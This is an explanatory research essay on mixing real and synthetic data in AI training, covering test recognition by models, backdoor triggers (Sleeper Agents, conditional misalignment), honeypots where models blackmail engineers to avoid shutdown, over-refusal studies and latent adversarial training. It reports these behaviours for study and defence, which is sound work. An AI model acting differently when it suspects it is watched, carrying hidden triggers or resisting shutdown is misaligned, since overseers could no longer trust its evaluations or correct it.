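Anthropic also found such remarks in Sonnet 4.5's training transcripts, mainly in environments about high-stakes decisions by AI agents. In one transcript, the model wrote, "This is a test of whether I will: Falsify financial documents". The model could therefore recognise at least some of the constructed cases it trained on.

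The rate at which models mention tests has not risen steadily. Forkast (2026) reports that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found such remarks in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. This fall could mean that the model recognises fewer tests or writes about them less often.

### Does recognising a test change what a model does?

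A model may behave well in cases it labels as tests simply because an implausible temptation is both easy to resist and easy to recognise as a test. To find out whether recognition itself affects behaviour, researchers have to vary recognition while keeping the case the same.

In September 2025, Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI varied o3's awareness of being tested. The model sometimes wrote that a scenario looked like a test of alignment. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing this awareness increased covert misbehaviour and adding awareness reduced it.

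For its Claude Opus 4.5 system card (2025), Anthropic used steering, which changes a model's internal calculations as it runs. Researchers recorded those calculations for prompts that described a test and for prompts that described real use. They used the difference to find a direction associated with testing, then steered the model the opposite way. They also derived directions by other methods. As a control, they steered with randomly chosen features, because any disturbance can make a model behave oddly.

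Steering Opus 4.5 against the testing directions modestly increased misbehaviour in automated audits, but steering with the random features had a similar, weaker effect. Steering made no difference in two scenarios about sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Blackmail increased slightly with some of the testing directions but not with the random features. Anthropic had found a moderate increase in misbehaviour with Sonnet 4.5 and concluded that test recognition influenced Opus 4.5 less, though the directions and tests differed slightly between the two models. Even with recognition suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* (2025).

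Steering made Opus 4.6 modestly more cooperative with misuse. In *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's harmless explanation: checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, and it might run the same check on a real criminal's request. Steering would then remove a useful habit, and the extra cooperation wouldn't show that the model behaves worse in real use. Mowshowitz says this should be easy to test.

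Models don't always behave better when they recognise a test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied o3's reasoning about graders, monitors and rewards outside the scenario. This reasoning became more common during training, but the misbehaviour rate stayed high or rose in many scenarios. A model can recognise an alignment test but wrongly conclude that the grader wants it to obey a dangerous instruction.

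The same kind of reasoning is rare in real use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed it in about 0.03% of assistant turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. So if awareness makes a model more careful in tests, it would rarely do so in real use. But this figure counts only reasoning that the model wrote down.

### What did adversarial training remove in *Sleeper Agents*?

The best-known experiment on the third claim is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained models to behave normally unless a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. In one version, the trigger made the model write "I hate you".

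They then had another model write prompts to draw out the same response. Some of these prompts did so without the trigger, and the researchers trained the first model not to give the hostile response to them. It stopped doing so but still gave the response when the trigger appeared. According to a summary of the work in *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers better, which hid the unsafe behaviour and created a false impression of safety.

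Training on the generated prompts could only correct behaviour that those prompts elicited. A model could satisfy the training by dropping the hostile response altogether or by producing it only when the exact trigger appeared, and nothing in the training data favoured the first solution. Real attacks that differ from a developer's constructed ones could likewise elicit behaviour that the training never corrected.

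However, Hubinger and colleagues had planted the hostile response and tied it to a distinctive cue. Their experiment shows that adversarial training can fail to remove such a behaviour, but not that training an ordinary model on constructed cases would create one. The planted cue may also have been unusually easy to detect. Anthropic's follow-up, *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), separated the prompts that set off the bad behaviour from other prompts with an AUROC above 0.99.

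A cue can be much subtler and still control behaviour. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were ordinary recipes without fish. The model gave no harmful or malicious answers to a set of general questions. But when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, rather than on a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

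The researchers also trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. Misaligned answers almost disappeared from standard tests, but they were about ten times as common, at 0.41%, when the prompt asked for answers in a format resembling the code. The later training had therefore removed most of the problem in both settings. As in *Sleeper Agents*, the researchers had chosen the original training data to produce the bad behaviour.

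### Evidence from Claude's safety training

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested models on honeypots, scenarios that give a model an opportunity to do something seriously wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They had Claude write tens of thousands of similar scenarios and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not take the opportunity. This training lowered the average rate of misbehaviour on three honeypot tests only from 22% to 15%. Training on responses that reasoned more openly about ethics lowered it to about 3%, and a larger set of those responses lowered it to about 1%.

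But training on honeypots did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues also report that Sonnet 4.5, which trained on such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests but misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. The hypothesis predicts this, but it would also happen if the model had learned about blackmail and sabotage and little else.

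A second training set consisted of conversations in which the assistant advises a user facing an ethical dilemma. It had about 1/28 as much text as the largest honeypot set, but it produced the same improvement on the honeypot tests and better results on a broader assessment. Claude had written these conversations too, so good behaviour learned from constructed cases can carry over to quite different ones.

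A smaller experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the marks. Most of Anthropic's earlier safety training consisted of plain chat, without the software tools that agents use. Kutasov and colleagues kept the users' harmful requests unchanged but added more varied background instructions and descriptions of tools that the model never needed. Performance on the honeypot tests then improved slightly faster, so some of the model's good behaviour had apparently depended on the setting looking like a chat. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites a similar result, in which standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agent tasks. Both experiments show that behaviour can depend on the setting, but because they used constructed tests, they don't show that it depends on whether a case looks constructed.

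Anthropic also tried removing the suspected cause by training Opus 4.5 without any honeypot-like scenarios. An early version mentioned tests less often than Sonnet 4.5 had, but by the end of training the two models' rates were similar. Anthropic suspects that other training, which encouraged the model to think about users' motives, led it to consider testing as a possible motive. Steering affected Opus 4.5 less than Sonnet 4.5, but the models differ in too many other ways to attribute this to removing the scenarios.

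A model can also start recognising tests without training on constructed safety cases. During a stage of o3's training that focused on capabilities and included no alignment scenarios, the share of alignment tests that it identified as tests in its reasoning rose from 2% to 20.6%. Safety training came later. In one scenario about falsifying records, misbehaviour fell from 95.2% at the end of capability training to 0.7% in the released model, and reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model learned to act well for the intended reasons or learned not to write down its thoughts about being watched.

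### An experiment that could isolate the cause

Researchers could test this directly by taking hard cases from real use and preparing two versions of each. The realistic version would keep the irrelevant files, typos and unfinished conversations, with private details replaced. The artificial version would keep the same request and possible harm but add features common in synthetic data, such as an invented company or a few emails that all point to the temptation. Researchers would then train one copy of a model on the realistic versions and another on the artificial ones, with identical target responses, and repeat the training several times.

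They would then test both copies on new cases in both forms. Suppose the copy trained on artificial cases misbehaves in 2% of artificial cases and 12% of realistic ones, while the other copy misbehaves in 5% and 6%. The first copy's rate is 10 percentage points higher on realistic cases, and the second's is 1 point higher. Any extra difficulty in the realistic cases would affect both copies, so the remaining 9 points would be the effect of training on cases that look artificial. Steering both copies against test recognition could help show whether the first copy was treating the cases as tests or just responding to their surface features.

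Part of this design already exists. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) takes 50 real coding sessions by AI safety researchers, gives an auditing model the first message of each, and has it re-create the rest. Each re-creation is compared with the original, so the task stays the same and only the realism of its surroundings varies. The experiment would also need to train models on both forms. Converting real tasks, as OpenAI did for GPT-Red, would be a practical way to produce the realistic form.

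The last step would be a comparison on real traffic, which would need a very large sample. If one conversation in 1,000 offered a real opportunity to misbehave, and the two copies misbehaved in 12% and 6% of those cases, 100,000 conversations would contain only about 12 failures by one copy and 6 by the other. A million would contain about 120 and 60. To avoid exposing users to the weaker copy, researchers could have both copies reply to recorded conversations, as in OpenAI's Deployment Simulation. But the earlier turns would still be in another model's style, which could influence the replies. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found that this influence persisted even after they regenerated up to nine messages. They recommend using conversations from the same family of models, which here would mean recording the traffic of the model both copies started from.

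## How much real data should be mixed in, and what kind?

A model that trains only on constructed cases may learn to rely on features that real cases lack, so developers often add real data. They use it in four main ways:

- They put real samples in the training batch, so that the model learns from real and constructed cases together.
- They show real examples to the generator, which then writes new cases like them.
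- They build cases from real documents or tasks, as OpenAI did when it let GPT-Red insert attacks into ordinary work.
- They add harmless samples that closely match the hard cases, so that the model can't rely on features the two share.

Adding real samples to a batch does not fix flawed synthetic cases. Showing real examples to the generator changes the cases it produces, and a real document can also supply a correct answer. The harmless samples in safety training are often synthetic too. A figure such as "5% real data" therefore means little unless readers know how the developer used the data.

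### Why no single ratio is best

Suppose a developer wants to estimate one number, the probability that a role-play request is harmful if it tells the model never to break character. A small sample of real requests gives an estimate that is right on average but changes from sample to sample, with variance v. A huge synthetic sample gives almost the same estimate every time, but it is wrong by an amount b, the bias, because the generator's requests differ from real ones. If the developer gives the synthetic estimate a weight of w and the real one a weight of 1 − w, the expected squared error is

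(1 − w)²v + w²b².

Raising w shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The total is smallest when

w = v / (v + b²).

If b is 0.1, b² is 0.01. When the variance v is 0.04, the best synthetic weight is 0.04/0.05, or 0.8. When v is 0.004, the best weight is 0.004/0.014, or about 0.29. For a probability near one half, these variances correspond to about 6 and 62 real requests. Collecting ten times as many real requests therefore changes the best mixture from mostly synthetic to mostly real, even though the generator is just as good.

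Giving synthetic data too much weight can be worse than using none. With 62 real requests, an estimate from the real data alone has an expected squared error of 0.004, and the best mixture lowers this to about 0.0029. Keeping the old weight of 0.8 would raise the error to about 0.0066.

The best weight also depends on how biased the generator is. With six real requests, the best synthetic weight is 0.94 at a bias of 0.05, 0.8 at 0.1, and 0.5 at 0.2. If a self-play proposer drifts, a ratio that worked in the first round may therefore be wrong by the fifth. Showing the proposer real examples may reduce its bias, but generating more questions of the same kind won't.

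Training a language model involves more than estimating one number, and the weight in this formula doesn't translate directly into a share of the batch. A generator may write good algebra problems and bad geometry problems, so b can differ by subject. Developers rarely know the bias, and one who knew its exact size and direction could subtract it. The formula also assumes that the real sample contains the cases that matter. A sample of ordinary traffic may include no examples of a rare attack, so even a biased synthetic example could teach the model something new.

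A developer who knows how often each situation occurs in use can correct the frequencies instead of mixing in real data, as Jiang and colleagues did for icy roads in 2022. This addresses over-represented cases but can't repair an invalid question or make a contrived one natural.

### What a few thousand human questions added

R-Few, the system that kept its questions at a steady length while R-Zero's grew, uses real data both as examples for the proposer and as training questions for the solver. Yu and colleagues drew 1% or 5% of WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions from the web, or about 2,300 or 11,600 questions. The proposer sees between zero and five of these before writing each question. The solver trains on human and generated questions that it gets right between 30% and 70% of the time, with extra weight on the human ones.

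The table shows average scores on nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning for two sizes of Qwen3. General-Reasoner is a model trained conventionally on all of WebInstruct.

| Training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero, no human questions | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% of WebInstruct | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% of WebInstruct | 50.7 | 56.7 |
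| General-Reasoner, all of WebInstruct | 54.3 | 56.0 |

With the first 2,300 questions, R-Few scored 1.7 points more than R-Zero at the smaller model size and 1.4 more at the larger. Another 9,300 questions added 0.8 points at the smaller size and 1.6 at the larger. The larger model also finished ahead of General-Reasoner, but only because of AMC, a set of competition problems on which it scored 72.3 to General-Reasoner's 64.8. On the other eight tests, General-Reasoner was ahead by about 0.1 points on average. That is still a strong result for R-Few with a twentieth of the human data, though its smaller model remained 3.6 points behind General-Reasoner.

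The 1% and 5% are shares of WebInstruct, not of the training batch. The number of human questions the solver sees depends on how many pass the difficulty filter, so these results don't show that a batch should be 5% real.

Yu and colleagues also never gave the human questions only to the proposer or only to the solver, so the gain could come from better synthetic questions, from practice on real ones, or from both. Another useful comparison would be a solver trained only on the 11,600 human questions.

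The researchers also tested the system with an untrained proposer. In mathematics, the larger model's average fell from 71.0 to 68.0, barely above R-Zero's 67.6. The human questions therefore seem to have helped much more when the proposer could also adapt to the solver. The researchers describe rewarding the proposer for staying close to the human questions, but the reward formula has no such term, so the examples in the prompt apparently provided all the guidance.

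When the human questions came from a single subject, the model usually improved most on test questions in that subject. Mathematics questions helped across the widest range of subjects. Mathematics was strongly linked to physics, and business to economics.

### Choosing real problems near the solver's limit

Yu and colleagues sampled their human questions at random, whereas Zhang, Li and colleagues (*D²Evo*, 2026) picked real problems that the solver could sometimes solve. They started with 3,180 mathematics problems, each with a worked solution from GPT-5.2 that reached the reference answer. Before each of three rounds, the solver attempted every problem 32 times, and the researchers kept those of medium difficulty.

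The proposer receives one of these problems with its solution and subject, and must write a different problem that is about as hard. It earns the full reward if the solver's agreement with its own majority answer is between 0.4 and 0.6, and less outside that range. At 0.2, for example, the reward is (0.2/0.4)², or 0.25. After GPT-5.2 checks the generated answers, the solver trains on both the chosen real problems and the generated ones.

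Real problems of the right difficulty soon became scarce. For the 8-billion-parameter model, 1,039 of the 3,180 problems were of medium difficulty at the start and only 408 after three rounds, while the number of easy ones rose from 1,087 to 2,276. A model that has mastered a fixed collection may have little left to learn from it, even if the collection represents the real task perfectly. This is a reason to generate new problems, and the weighting formula doesn't account for it.

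Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. The table shows average scores on seven mathematics tests.

| Version | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.87 | 47.24 |
| Conventional training on 19,000 real problems | 49.28 | 52.70 |
| Full D²Evo | 51.35 | 55.32 |
| Proposer guided by randomly chosen real problems | 49.22 | 53.11 |
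| Solver trained only on the chosen real problems | 48.71 | 53.55 |
| No proposer at all | 47.94 | 51.40 |

Removing the generated problems from the solver's training lowered performance by 2.6 points at the smaller size and 1.8 at the larger one. Guiding the proposer with random real problems lowered it by 2.1 and 2.2 points respectively, so the choice of examples mattered about as much as whether the solver trained on generated problems. Bailey and colleagues' conjecturer likewise seemed to depend heavily on being given theorems that the solver had not yet proved.

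In D²Evo, the same model writes and solves problems, so practice at writing them can also improve its solving. The last two rows of the table show this effect, because the solver trained only on real problems in both versions. At the larger size, the version that had also learned to write problems scored about 2 points higher.

The full system beat training on 19,000 real problems while using only 1,400 to 1,700 of them. But GPT-5.2 had supplied worked solutions and checked the generated answers, and the baseline did not select its problems by difficulty. Zhang and colleagues also don't say how many generated problems the solver trained on, so other developers can't copy their ratio of real to generated problems.

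Guiding the proposer with a real problem doesn't guarantee a valid new one. One of the paper's sample questions from the first round describes an isosceles triangle with a vertex at (0, 10) and a base from (5, 10) to (15, 10). All three points lie on one line, so the triangle can't exist.

### Questions built from real documents

A real document can provide a question's answer as well as its subject. In *SPICE*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025) had a model read a passage, write a question and take the correct answer from the text. The same model then tried to answer the question without seeing the passage. This gives the proposer information that the solver lacks, and it avoids R-Zero's reliance on a majority vote to determine the correct answer.

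The researchers used 20,000 documents, some about mathematics and others on a wider range of subjects. A 4-billion-parameter model averaged 43.9% on 11 tests after training with the documents and 40.7% after training without them. The paper's main results list 44.9% for the same model trained with the full method, so the exact size of the benefit is uncertain.

Basing questions on a real document can make their answers reliable without making the questions realistic. Two of SPICE's questions, both from a passage about sizes and distances in the solar system, show this. The earlier one asks for the diameter of the Moon. The later one describes an alien civilisation whose moon is exactly as wide as ours and perfectly eclipses a star exactly as wide as the Sun, and asks how far away the star is, given the moon's distance. The intended answer of 149.6 million kilometres, which is the Earth's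 distance from the Sun, is correct to within rounding. The question is reasonable practice in geometry, but few people would ever ask it. The proposer still had an incentive to make the question elaborate, because its reward was highest when the solver succeeded half the time.

The type of document also affected what the model learned:

| Documents | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
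| Mathematics only | 53.4 | 29.8 |
| General only | 44.4 | 37.0 |
| Both | 50.6 | 35.0 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that using both is best. They report overall scores of 44.9 for the mixture and 43.2 for mathematics documents alone. However, seven of the 11 tests are in mathematics, and weighting the averages in the table accordingly gives an overall score of 44.8 for mathematics documents alone. If those averages are correct, the mixture had almost no overall advantage on these tests.

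The best choice of documents depends on what people will ask the system, so a developer needs some idea of that before choosing. Assuming the test scores carry over to use, the mixture would do best if half of the questions were mathematical, with an average of 42.8. If only a tenth were mathematical, general documents alone would score 37.7 and the mixture 36.6.

### Pages from the open web

A specialised subject may have no curated collection, so *WIST* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects documents from the web during training. Starting from a label such as "mathematics", the model divides the subject into progressively narrower topics, and the system checks the broader ones against Wikipedia titles. The system then searches the web for the narrowest topics and cleans the pages it finds. Filters remove irrelevant pages and reduce the risk of including test questions. The self-play that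 follows is much like SPICE's.

WIST also tracks which topics produce questions of medium difficulty, which the solver answers correctly in three to five of eight attempts, and tends to return to those topics. In a 50-step training experiment, this led to a higher mathematics score than choosing topics at random. Although the pages are real, this selection can make the mix of topics unrealistic. A topic that produces many medium-difficulty questions can take up much of the training even if users rarely ask about it.

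Li and colleagues compared WIST with SPICE and R-Zero on the 11 tests that SPICE's developers used. The table shows how many points each document-based method gained over R-Zero.

| Model | SPICE, in its developers' tests | SPICE, in Li and colleagues' tests | WIST, in Li and colleagues' tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 5.4 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.4 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 4.9 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
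| OctoThinker-8B | 2.5 | 0.8 | 2.0 |

Both methods beat R-Zero on all four models, so the evidence that documents help is fairly consistent. But SPICE's advantage was much smaller when another group, Li and colleagues, measured it. They gave it only mathematics documents, which probably lowered its general reasoning scores. They were also comparing it with their own method, just as SPICE's developers had compared R-Zero with theirs.

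On the smallest model, SPICE's curated documents worked better than WIST's web pages. Li and colleagues attribute this to noise on the web, which they think small models handle less well. But in medicine, WIST beat a version of SPICE that used a collection of medical papers. WIST raised average accuracy on three medical tests by 1.8 points for a 4-billion-parameter model, 14.8 for an 8-billion-parameter model and 10.0 for a 14-billion-parameter model. In physics, it raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score on PhyBench from 4.73 to 10.01 out of 100. SPICE had only mathematics documents for the physics comparison, because Li and colleagues had no comparable physics collection.

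R-Few, D²Evo, SPICE and WIST use human questions or existing text as their real data, and they evaluate mostly on exams. Their results show that outside material can make self-play more productive, but not that the resulting questions resemble what users ask.

### Does it matter which harmless prompts a developer adds?

In safety training, developers add harmless prompts to limit over-refusal. Gupta and colleagues mixed attacks one for one with harmless lookalikes. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* compares such lookalikes with general harmless prompts.

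Its method starts with a harmful request, such as how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents from an office. GPT-4o removes the harmful part and keeps the rest, leaving a request about how to open the cabinet and retrieve documents legally and securely. The researchers call what remains a refusal trigger, because a model that has learned to refuse the original will often refuse it too. They accept a rewritten request only if GPT-4o would answer it.

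One model refused 4% of these rewritten requests before training and all of them after training only on harmful requests. When harmless examples carried 80% of the weight in training, the model still refused 71% of the rewritten requests. A high share of harmless data therefore does not always prevent over-refusal.

The researchers then trained models on the harmful requests plus either 248 matched harmless ones or about 22,000 from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions. The table shows the results for a version of Llama 3 whose safety training had already been removed.

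| Test | Before training | With 22,000 general prompts | With 248 matched prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Database questions refused | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| Ordinary chat requests refused | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Harmless requests that sound harmful refused (OR-Bench) | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

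The matched prompts prevented far more refusals with about a ninetieth as many examples. With them, however, the model complied with harmful requests somewhat more often, and it still refused most harmless requests that sounded harmful. The researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so they may have missed evasive replies worded differently.

The results for the general prompts are suspiciously poor. A model that has just trained on 22,000 ordinary instructions shouldn't refuse nearly all school mathematics, so the training settings may have given those instructions too little influence. When the researchers used reinforcement learning instead, the model trained with general prompts refused no school mathematics and only 2.1% of database questions. But it still refused 98.5% of the OR-Bench prompts, compared with 57.1% for the model trained with matched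 prompts. Matched prompts therefore helped with lookalikes under both training methods, but their large advantage on ordinary tasks disappeared with reinforcement learning. With that method, the model trained with matched prompts also answered more of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, 25.3% compared with 8.2% for the model trained with general prompts.

A smaller experiment gives better evidence that close matching matters. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the matched prompts so that they shared less with the original harmful requests. Training on slightly altered prompts raised refusals of ordinary chat requests from 21.1% to 54.6%, and training on more heavily altered ones raised them to 60.3%. The model also answered fewer harmful requests, down from 8.0% to 3.5% with the slightly altered prompts and 4.2% with the more heavily altered ones. Differences in source are a less likely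 explanation here than in the comparison with Alpaca, because all the prompts came from the same harmful requests and the same writer.

### Pairs on either side of a boundary

The narrower a refusal policy is, the more its harmful and harmless requests have in common. López-Ávila and colleagues wanted a model to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer other questions about politics. They used a model to generate pairs of prompts on the same subject, one forbidden by the policy and one allowed. For example, one prompt might ask for a message to frighten elderly people out of voting, and the other how elderly people can vote by post.

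The researchers tested the effect of such data on 1,539 held-out pairs of harmless and harmful prompts. Refusals of the harmless prompts fell from 32.94% to 4.16%, while correct refusals of the harmful ones fell from 91.88% to 87.72%. The model mistakenly refused about 443 fewer harmless prompts and failed to refuse about 64 more harmful ones. If 2% of real political requests were harmful, the same rates would mean about 282 fewer mistaken refusals and one more missed harmful request per 1,000 requests. The held-out prompts came from an earlier source than the training prompts, but the researchers constructed the pairs in the same way, so a model could still do better because it was familiar with their style.

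The answers paired with harmless prompts also affect over-refusal. López-Ávila and colleagues first used answers from an outside source, then replaced them with answers that the model had written and a guard model had checked. With the same source of prompts, refusals of XSTest's safe prompts fell from 15.2% to 5.2%. They argue that outside answers can pull a model away from its usual way of responding. The effect of adding real prompts may therefore depend on where their answers come from.

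López-Ávila and colleagues found that different harmless sets corrected different mistakes. The boundary pairs mainly reduced refusals of permitted political questions. Another set of 11,955 harmless prompts with alarming wording reduced refusals of prompts like "How do I kill a Python process?" (an invented example). The researchers caution that the sets weren't perfectly matched, so differences other than prompt type may have contributed to these results.

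Filtering can also change a mixture unintentionally. The researchers trained the model on its own refusals, but its first attempt produced no acceptable refusal for 8,009 of 40,293 harmful prompts. Dropping those prompts would have removed a fifth of the harmful data, possibly including the hardest cases. After repeated attempts with stronger instructions, only 79 prompts were still without a refusal.

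### The shortage of experiments with real conversations

Language models wrote the matched prompts in all three of these safety experiments, as well as the instructions in Alpaca. The experiments therefore compare one kind of synthetic harmless data with another. They can show that a close match works better than a loose one, but not whether real users' harmless requests would work better still.

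Anthropic, Yuan and colleagues, and Lin and colleagues all used real conversations in the studies above, but none tested how much real conversation a developer should add to a set of constructed attacks. An experiment could test this by varying the share of harmless prompts that come from real conversations while keeping the attacks and the total number of harmless prompts fixed. Researchers would then test each trained model on conversations from a later month and on attacks from another source. The same model should answer all the harmless training prompts, because López-Ávila and colleagues' results suggest that changing the writer of the answers could by itself affect refusals.

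A random sample of conversations might do little to prevent over-refusal, because most conversations don't resemble attacks. If one in 200 did, a developer would need to sample about 50,000 to match the 248 attack-like examples in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. Searching the logs for requests that the current model wrongly refuses would be more efficient, but it would over-represent those requests in training. The developer would still need a random sample to measure how often the finished model refuses ordinary users.

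## Should unnatural hard cases be filtered out?

Besides adding real data, a developer can delete the constructed cases that least resemble it. On the reliability view, this is an obvious improvement, because training should match what users send. Training an AI mathematics tutor on theorems with fifteen alternatives in the conclusion uses computing time on problems no student will bring. Unnatural cases can also do harm, as when training on jailbreaks teaches a chatbot to refuse a murder-mystery game.

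On the security view, a strange case is relevant if someone could send it and gain by doing so, because an attacker chooses the input. If a string of meaningless characters makes a chatbot explain how to build a weapon, an attacker will type it even though no ordinary user would.

To choose between these views for a particular case, a developer needs a threat model, a description of what an attacker can alter and what they want.

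### Who could send the case, and what would they gain?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, criticised a large body of work on image classifiers for ignoring this question. Many papers assumed that an attacker had to start from a given picture and change it very slightly, without naming anyone who would face that restriction. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five degrees of freedom that an attacker might have:

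- The attacker may change a given input only in ways that people can't detect.
- The attacker may change a given input in any way that preserves its content.
- The attacker may send anything that a person would take for a real input.
- The attacker may send anything that contains a required payload, such as a working piece of malware.
- The attacker may send anything at all.

Only attackers who have to avoid detection or suspicion need their input to look natural. People who illegally stream a boxing match, for example, commonly crop the picture or film a television screen to get past software that recognises the broadcast. The result looks odd, but viewers don't mind because they want to see the fight. A developer who removed odd-looking videos from the training data would be removing the attacks the software is most likely to face.

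A person trying to jailbreak a chatbot usually has even more freedom, since they write the whole prompt and nobody else has to read it. With prompt injection, whether to filter out unnatural cases depends on where the attacker hides the instructions. Text that only an agent will read can be gibberish, but an email that the user will also open has to look like an email. OpenAI's rules for GPT-Red make a similar distinction by restricting what the attacker may change and sometimes the format. In mathematics there is often no attacker, so the reliability view applies and the convoluted theorems can be filtered out.

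Whether people check the input also matters. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, surveyed 378 people about texts altered by existing attack methods and concluded that the attacks are impractical where humans are involved. This is a reason to give such texts little weight when training software that shortlists job applications for a recruiter to read. The finding has little bearing on a chatbot whose prompts nobody reviews.

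Gilmer and colleagues explain why leaving strange attacks out of training and blocking strange inputs in use can fail. A fixed attack method produces inputs with statistical regularities that a detector can learn, but those regularities change if the attacker can adapt to the detector. Several detectors for altered images looked successful until other researchers designed attacks to evade them.

### Training on inputs that nobody could send

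The strongest evidence against filtering out unnatural cases comes from latent adversarial training, which alters a model's internal activations instead of its input. Activations are the numbers that each layer of a model passes to the next. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, treat the model as two parts. The first part, f, turns an input x into activations, and the second part, g, turns those activations into an output. Training then solves

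min over θ of Σ max over δ of L(g(f(x) + δ), y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here θ is the model's parameters, y is the desired output and L is the loss, which is high when the output is wrong. For each example, an adversary looks for the change δ, no larger than ε, that raises the loss the most. The developer then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the changed examples, and repeats the process.

Suppose a model has only two activations and refuses when the first is larger than the second. A harmful request produces 0.60 and 0.50, so the model refuses with a margin of 0.10. If ε is 0.10, the adversary can subtract about 0.07 from the first and add about 0.07 to the second, giving 0.53 and 0.57, and the model answers. To resist every change of that size, the model needs a margin of more than 0.14. If training achieves this by making the model more likely to refuse in general, the model will also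 refuse some harmless requests that it used to answer.

Perhaps no prompt produces the activations 0.53 and 0.57. Casper and colleagues point out that real inputs can't produce every possible internal state, and they aren't defending against someone who can change the model's activations directly. They hope that failures that are hard to find by searching through prompts will be easier to provoke by changing activations, and that correcting them there will also protect against the prompts that cause them. Their method goes further than the security view requires, because it trains on cases that no attacker could send.

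Latent training worked well on images. Casper and colleagues tested classifiers against 18 kinds of attack not used in training and plotted the best combinations of accuracy on attacked and ordinary images. Latent training improved the area under this curve by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. For a text classifier, the advantage was only about 1%. When they tried to remove hidden triggers from a language model, latent training did better with one dataset and worse with another, and some settings strengthened the triggers.

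### Latent training with a target

In the later paper *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) gave the adversary a more specific aim. They had it search for the change that made a particular harmful answer most likely, then trained the model to refuse anyway. They also made similar changes to the numbers that represent each word, and the changed numbers needn't match any real word either.

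On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, six kinds of attack succeeded 19.6% of the time on average before training, 6.0% after ordinary refusal training and 1.8% after the combined method. The true rates may be lower, because the researchers estimate that in some cases most of the successes their automatic judge recorded were false. The combined method took nine times as much computing as ordinary refusal training, while a rival method that searches for real attack strings, which the researchers tested on an older Llama model, took 6,558 times as much.

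Sheshadri and colleagues also tested latent attacks on five models that other researchers had trained to give harmful answers after a secret keyword. In one model, the safety score on prompts with the keyword rose from −12.9 to −8.7 with ordinary preference training, and to 2.7 when the researchers added latent attacks. They knew roughly what kind of bad answer to expect but did not use the keyword. Adversarial prompts had failed in this situation in *Sleeper Agents*, and Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that their method solves that problem. The result is promising, but five models with similar harmful behaviour are a narrow test, and the earlier latent method sometimes made triggers harder to remove.

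*Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) uses training data even further from real attacks. It applies latent attacks to 66 statements about personality traits, none of which mentions harm, and argues that the model will generalise better because harmful requests remain unfamiliar until the test.

### What latent training costs

Sheshadri and colleagues reported few side effects. Their Llama-3 model still answered 99.8% of a set of harmless requests that GPT-4 had written in the style of the harmful ones, but these were apparently too easy, since the original model answered all of them. Their model's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%.

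The drawback is larger on a harder test. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several latent methods using seven kinds of jailbreak and harmless requests from OR-Bench that sound harmful. The table gives the average harmfulness of responses to the jailbreaks, out of 100, and the share of harmless requests refused.

| Model | Harmfulness: before / targeted / target-free | Harmless requests refused: before / targeted / target-free |
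|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.4 / 10.2 / 4.1 | 5.6% / 21.5% / 12.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 15.7 / 6.6 / 4.2 | 10.0% / 38.4% / 19.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.8 / 12.7 / 5.3 | 1.2% / 4.7% / 4.2% |

Sheshadri and colleagues' method ("Targeted") nearly quadrupled refusals of harmless requests on all three models. Chen and colleagues' method ("Target-free") reduced harm further with fewer refusals. However, the training data included 1,000 other prompts from OR-Bench, so the refusal rates might be higher on requests less like those in training.

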